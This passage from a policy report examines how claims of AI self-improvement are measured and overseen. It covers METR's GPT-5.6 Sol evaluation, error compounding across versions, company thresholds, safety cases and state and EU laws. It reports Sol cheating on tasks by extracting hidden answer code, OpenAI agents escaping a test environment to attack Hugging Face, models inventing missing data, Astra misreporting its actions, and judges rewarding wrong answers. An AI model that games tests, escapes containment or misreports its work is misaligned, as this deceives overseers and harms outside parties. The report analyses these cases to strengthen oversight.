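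This evidence is independent, but it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, gave similar results, which makes a fault peculiar to one model less likely. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

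The rejections also do not refute OpenAI's claim about interns, which covers only well-defined tasks. The disagreement is about how much of AI development needs the kind of judgement the agents lacked. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents already excel at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress depends on open-ended research.

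### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off ever faster progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out what would be required for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that better AI could drive alone, without growth in the number of researchers or in computing power.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which researchers improve A, and C the capabilities of AI systems. The condition is

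ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be small because the easy ideas are found first. The product is the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems that find more improvements.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.3, that a 1% rise in A raises capabilities by 2%, and that each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The total is 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so the growth rate of A falls unless the laboratory adds people or computers. If each 1% rise in capabilities instead sped up discovery by 0.4%, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate even without more people or computers. The acceleration could still stop if computing power, data or human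 judgement became a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the condition with real data, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that to meet the condition, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, 9% gains compound to about 2.4 times the original productivity and 15% gains to about 4 times.

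This suggests that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger and could reach that threshold soon. They call the 9% a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it comes from reported productivity gains, such as those in surveys. The analysis is independent, but some of its data may have the same weaknesses as the laboratories' own reports.

Better figures would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found almost no data on how much laboratories spend running AI models for research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work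 on safety, and whether people can still oversee research as it speeds up.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an outside tester can report a measurement that depends on a disputed choice. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

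The time horizon depends on how the tester counts these attempts, so METR (2026) published all three answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of handling the attempts in which Sol cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because nobody found out whether it could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

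METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, readers would have had no reason to doubt it, and a company that wanted an impressive number could have quoted the last, which is at least 23 times larger. An honest verdict can include all three figures if it gives the conditions for each.

Based on other evidence, METR nonetheless believed that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This outside judgement therefore rests partly on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" level, which METR's post does not address.

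METR also disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. For this reason, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for such assessments, although companies give it access to their models. It lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Companies don't have to wait for METR's results before releasing a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has limited capacity, so it sometimes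 measures a model long after its release or not at all.

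## What overseers lose when claims and evidence differ

Overseers use claims about self-improvement to decide how much work to give a system, which checks to keep and when to apply stricter safeguards. An exaggerated claim can lead them to trust a system too much. An understated or unpublished claim can be just as harmful, because overseers may not realise they need to make these decisions.

### Four mismatches and the decisions they spoil

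An overstated gain encourages people to hand over work to AI systems too early. For example, a company that believed Sakana AI's original speed-up claims might have let the AI CUDA Engineer rewrite its training code without review.

A less obvious overstatement is to treat a better system as proof of a better improvement process. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90 studies, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select changes, but only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested each outcome independently. Twenty-six studies claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure with the same starting system and budget.

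The starting system matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any editing procedure gains 1 point on a well-organised file agent and 8 points on a badly organised one. If the old procedure were tested on the first agent and the new procedure on the second, the new one would look eight times better even though the two are equally good. An overseer who relied on that comparison might let the agent edit itself with less supervision.

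An overstated safety proof can lead developers to remove checks they still need. A developer who trusted CryptoProver's early figure of 97.1% might have stopped testing code whose proofs relied on false axioms. Even a valid proof about one safeguard doesn't justify removing the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar lesson from an incident in July, when the company's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone to contain its most capable models, and it monitors all internal use of those models with tools.

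When a developer understates a gain, a system can pass a capability threshold without anyone noticing. A threshold of 100 hours, for example, would fall between METR's lowest and highest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so whether the model had passed it would depend on how METR counted cheating. A developer can also leave a gain out of a report. Someone who assessed Sol's risks from its system card alone would not have learned that it had helped train another model. Overstating a capability can trigger expensive safeguards too soon, but a company can usually correct that mistake by measuring again.

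If a gap between claims and evidence is unmarked, inspectors don't know where to look. GNATprove proved every obligation for the SSH code by Philipp's agents, but there was a mistake in the encryption keys. An inspector who saw only the proof result would have had no reason to examine the keys. AI agents can also fill gaps with invented material. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test in which seven models had to work with missing data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. With disclosure, an inspector would at least have known which results to reject.

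### How errors build up from one version to the next

Suppose each version of the file agent helps approve the next, and each of 50 approvals has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%. On average, one of the 50 approvals is wrong.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive versions share code, training and blind spots. In the extreme case, one blind spot affects every approval, so the 50 approvals are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error then falls to 2%, but the average number of errors is still one. The rare failure is also much worse, because the agent accepts 50 bad changes and its approvals show no sign of a problem.

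One error can also make later ones more likely. Suppose the first bad change damages the agent's ability to review code, so that each later approval has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is still 64%, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 4.3.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers must both approve each change, and each is wrong 2% of the time:

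| Errors that the two reviewers share | Chance of at least one bad approval in 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 64% |

Audits have the same weakness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider an AI judge that guides a system's development and a separate grader that audits the result. On average, the audit overstates the true gain by

λ × (b₁ − b₀)

Here b₀ and b₁ are the judge's bias in favour of the original and final systems, and λ is how much of that bias the auditor shares. λ is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the judge's and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. For example, if the judge favours long reports and updates have made the agent's reports longer, the bias might rise by 10 points. An auditor with a λ of 0.6 would then overstate the gain by 6 points, even on tasks the agent had never seen.

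Using another company's model as the auditor does not guarantee a low λ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's own judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. To estimate λ, overseers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the result, a fixed set of answers marked by people, or a panel of experts.

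An outside measure can stop errors from building up. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of a 30-billion-parameter model's training for several weeks without human involvement. Its development score reached record highs while its performance on an outside measure stayed the same. Without that measure, the record scores would have looked like progress. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a high development score against a candidate.

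### Human review as an outside check

A person can provide evidence from outside an automatic gate, though people also make mistakes.

The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng also serves as a small test of human review. An AI assistant first classified the evidence in each study, and a person then classified a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. They disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from the AI, sided with the person on 174 of them. The test covered only one assistant and one kind of task, but it shows that an AI reviewer's answers can need a lot of correction.

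Human review adds much less if people see only what the system reports about itself. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A manager who approved changes based on such a model's summaries would act on its errors. Reviewers therefore need some direct access to the code, test results and activity logs, and enough time to examine them.

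### Thresholds that companies assess for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that a model can cross in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
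- AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the normal rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to research. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, so its own figures for code per engineer are not enough to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

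The rate of progress could also hide a large AI contribution. If a company hired fewer researchers or ran short of computing power while AI took over more of the research, the overall rate might never double. That would leave the first test to detect the change, and that test requires AI to replace the whole research staff.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its evaluation results, safeguards and reasoning. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones did. The policy requires Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists, but doesn't require it to separate what it has proved from what it has tested or assumed.

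Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the redactions are so extensive that readers cannot assess the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders or governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met, so an understated gain could prevent the review that might have exposed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request a review at any time, and the company says it wants outside reviews to become normal practice. A separate annual third-party review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

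Anthropic's promise to delay development also depends on its own measurements. It applies if the company has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay as necessary while it believed it had a significant lead.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Overseers can confirm that pace only after months of rapid progress, so they would need earlier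 evidence to act in time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to meet Californian and European rules, covers some models that the company uses only internally, when those models might evade oversight.

### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges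 that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Bu Shuqing describes the guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone outside the team then writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses and estimating the risk separately, and the team must reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

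The dissenting report is the closest the guidelines come to requiring disclosure of partial verification, since a good critic would list the untested assumptions. But this disclosure is mainly internal. According to Bu, OpenAI's oversight committee and auditors have access to the safety case, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

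Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, as the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI would let third parties assess safety while a model was still in training or development.

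Embedded evaluators could see failed experiments, changes to tests and internal uses of a model that never appear in a system card. This would help most with unreported gains, which outsiders cannot detect by testing only released models. However, a promise of access does not determine what evidence the companies must produce or whether evaluators may publish the gaps they find. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its assessment of Sol.

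### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

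SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state could learn of a self-improving research system before any release. But the law sets no standard of proof and does not require developers to list which proof obligations remain unproved. An omission might break the law if it made a statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading, but the rule would usually not cover an exaggerated claim about research productivity.

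In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which builds on the Californian law and adds independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits are not required until 1 January 2028. The law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

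Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that auditors must look for "material gaps" and that developers must publish audit summaries. An auditor might report a missing test as a gap if the developer's framework promised that test. But a developer could comply fully with a framework that measures self-improvement badly, so a clean audit would not show that the developer's claims about self-improvement were true.

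The Illinois transparency reports come closer to requiring developers to disclose who checked what. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a developer must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must also submit periodic summaries of risks from internal use, though the law exempts some of this information from public records requests.

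The Illinois law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An agent that improves by rewriting its own prompts and tools adds nothing to that total. Its developer would still have duties if the underlying model was already above the limit, but it is unclear when new prompts and tools would make the model "substantially modified."

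The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission stronger powers to investigate. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

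If the Commission asked a provider for its unproved assumptions and the provider left them out, its answer could be "incomplete" and so break the law. But the duty depends on the request, and the Act does not require providers to publish every gap. Its rules also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### Too little research on measurement

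Overseers cannot enforce a threshold unless someone can tell when a system has crossed it. In their July 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu identify "governance-grade measurement" as the field's most underpopulated area. They mean auditable evidence of what a training process is and is not improving, including ways to show that it has not improved itself past a threshold. They found essentially no technical literature on this. Such work would be only part of the survey's theory, limits and safety category, which contained 60 of the 1,250 papers, or about 5%.

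That percentage is a rough guide. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their search terms influenced the size of each category, and they added 379 papers on other subjects to fill gaps. They also had no access to companies' unpublished work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) repeats their conclusion and notes that two other surveys list evaluation as an open problem. This evidence supports the general concern but does not independently confirm that measurement for governance is the most neglected area.

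### Objections to stricter disclosure

Once a team has decided which obligations it has proved, tested or assumed, listing them takes little time or money. Companies can reasonably object that better evidence takes more of both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter safeguards caused OpenAI significant costs and research delays, and that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. But these costs, delays and extra computing come mostly from producing evidence and containing models. If a team cannot list its obligations this way, overseers should take that into account when they judge its claim.

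A company that bears these costs alone may also lose ground to competitors. Common rules would reduce this problem. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. But in December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reported that OpenAI's latest proposal for shared limits did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check.

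The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, because a public list of untested safeguards could help attackers as well as competitors. A company can instead give auditors the full list and publish a shorter version that marks each omission. Anthropic's policy takes this approach when outside review is required. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that are legally necessary, and they comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version are justified.

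This works only if reviewers have access and independence, and critics can point out that many auditors have neither. Anthropic concedes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. It would choose the reviewers itself, although it plans to pick ones with no financial interest in the company and let them criticise it publicly. Embedded evaluators may get better access, but they could come to depend on the company's goodwill. Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem, but the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. Until then, auditors should state what they could not see, so readers do not mistake missing access for a clean result.

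None of these company policies or laws demands a formal proof, which answers another objection, that demanding strict proof would stop useful work because nobody can prove most improvements to an AI agent. Anthropic refers to strong arguments and OpenAI to structured evidence, both of which can include tests. Developers can also make a smaller claim. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest matching the evidence to each claim, so that a team claiming only a better product has to test only the product. The team would need repeated runs to claim that its process works reliably, and comparisons from the same starting point to claim that the process itself has improved.

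A strict standard could still block a safe system, just as a sound gate rejects good changes it cannot verify. For a file-sorting routine, testing and a saved copy of the old version may be enough. Delays are much easier to justify when a system will help train and approve its successors, because a mistake may then affect the evidence overseers would use to find it.
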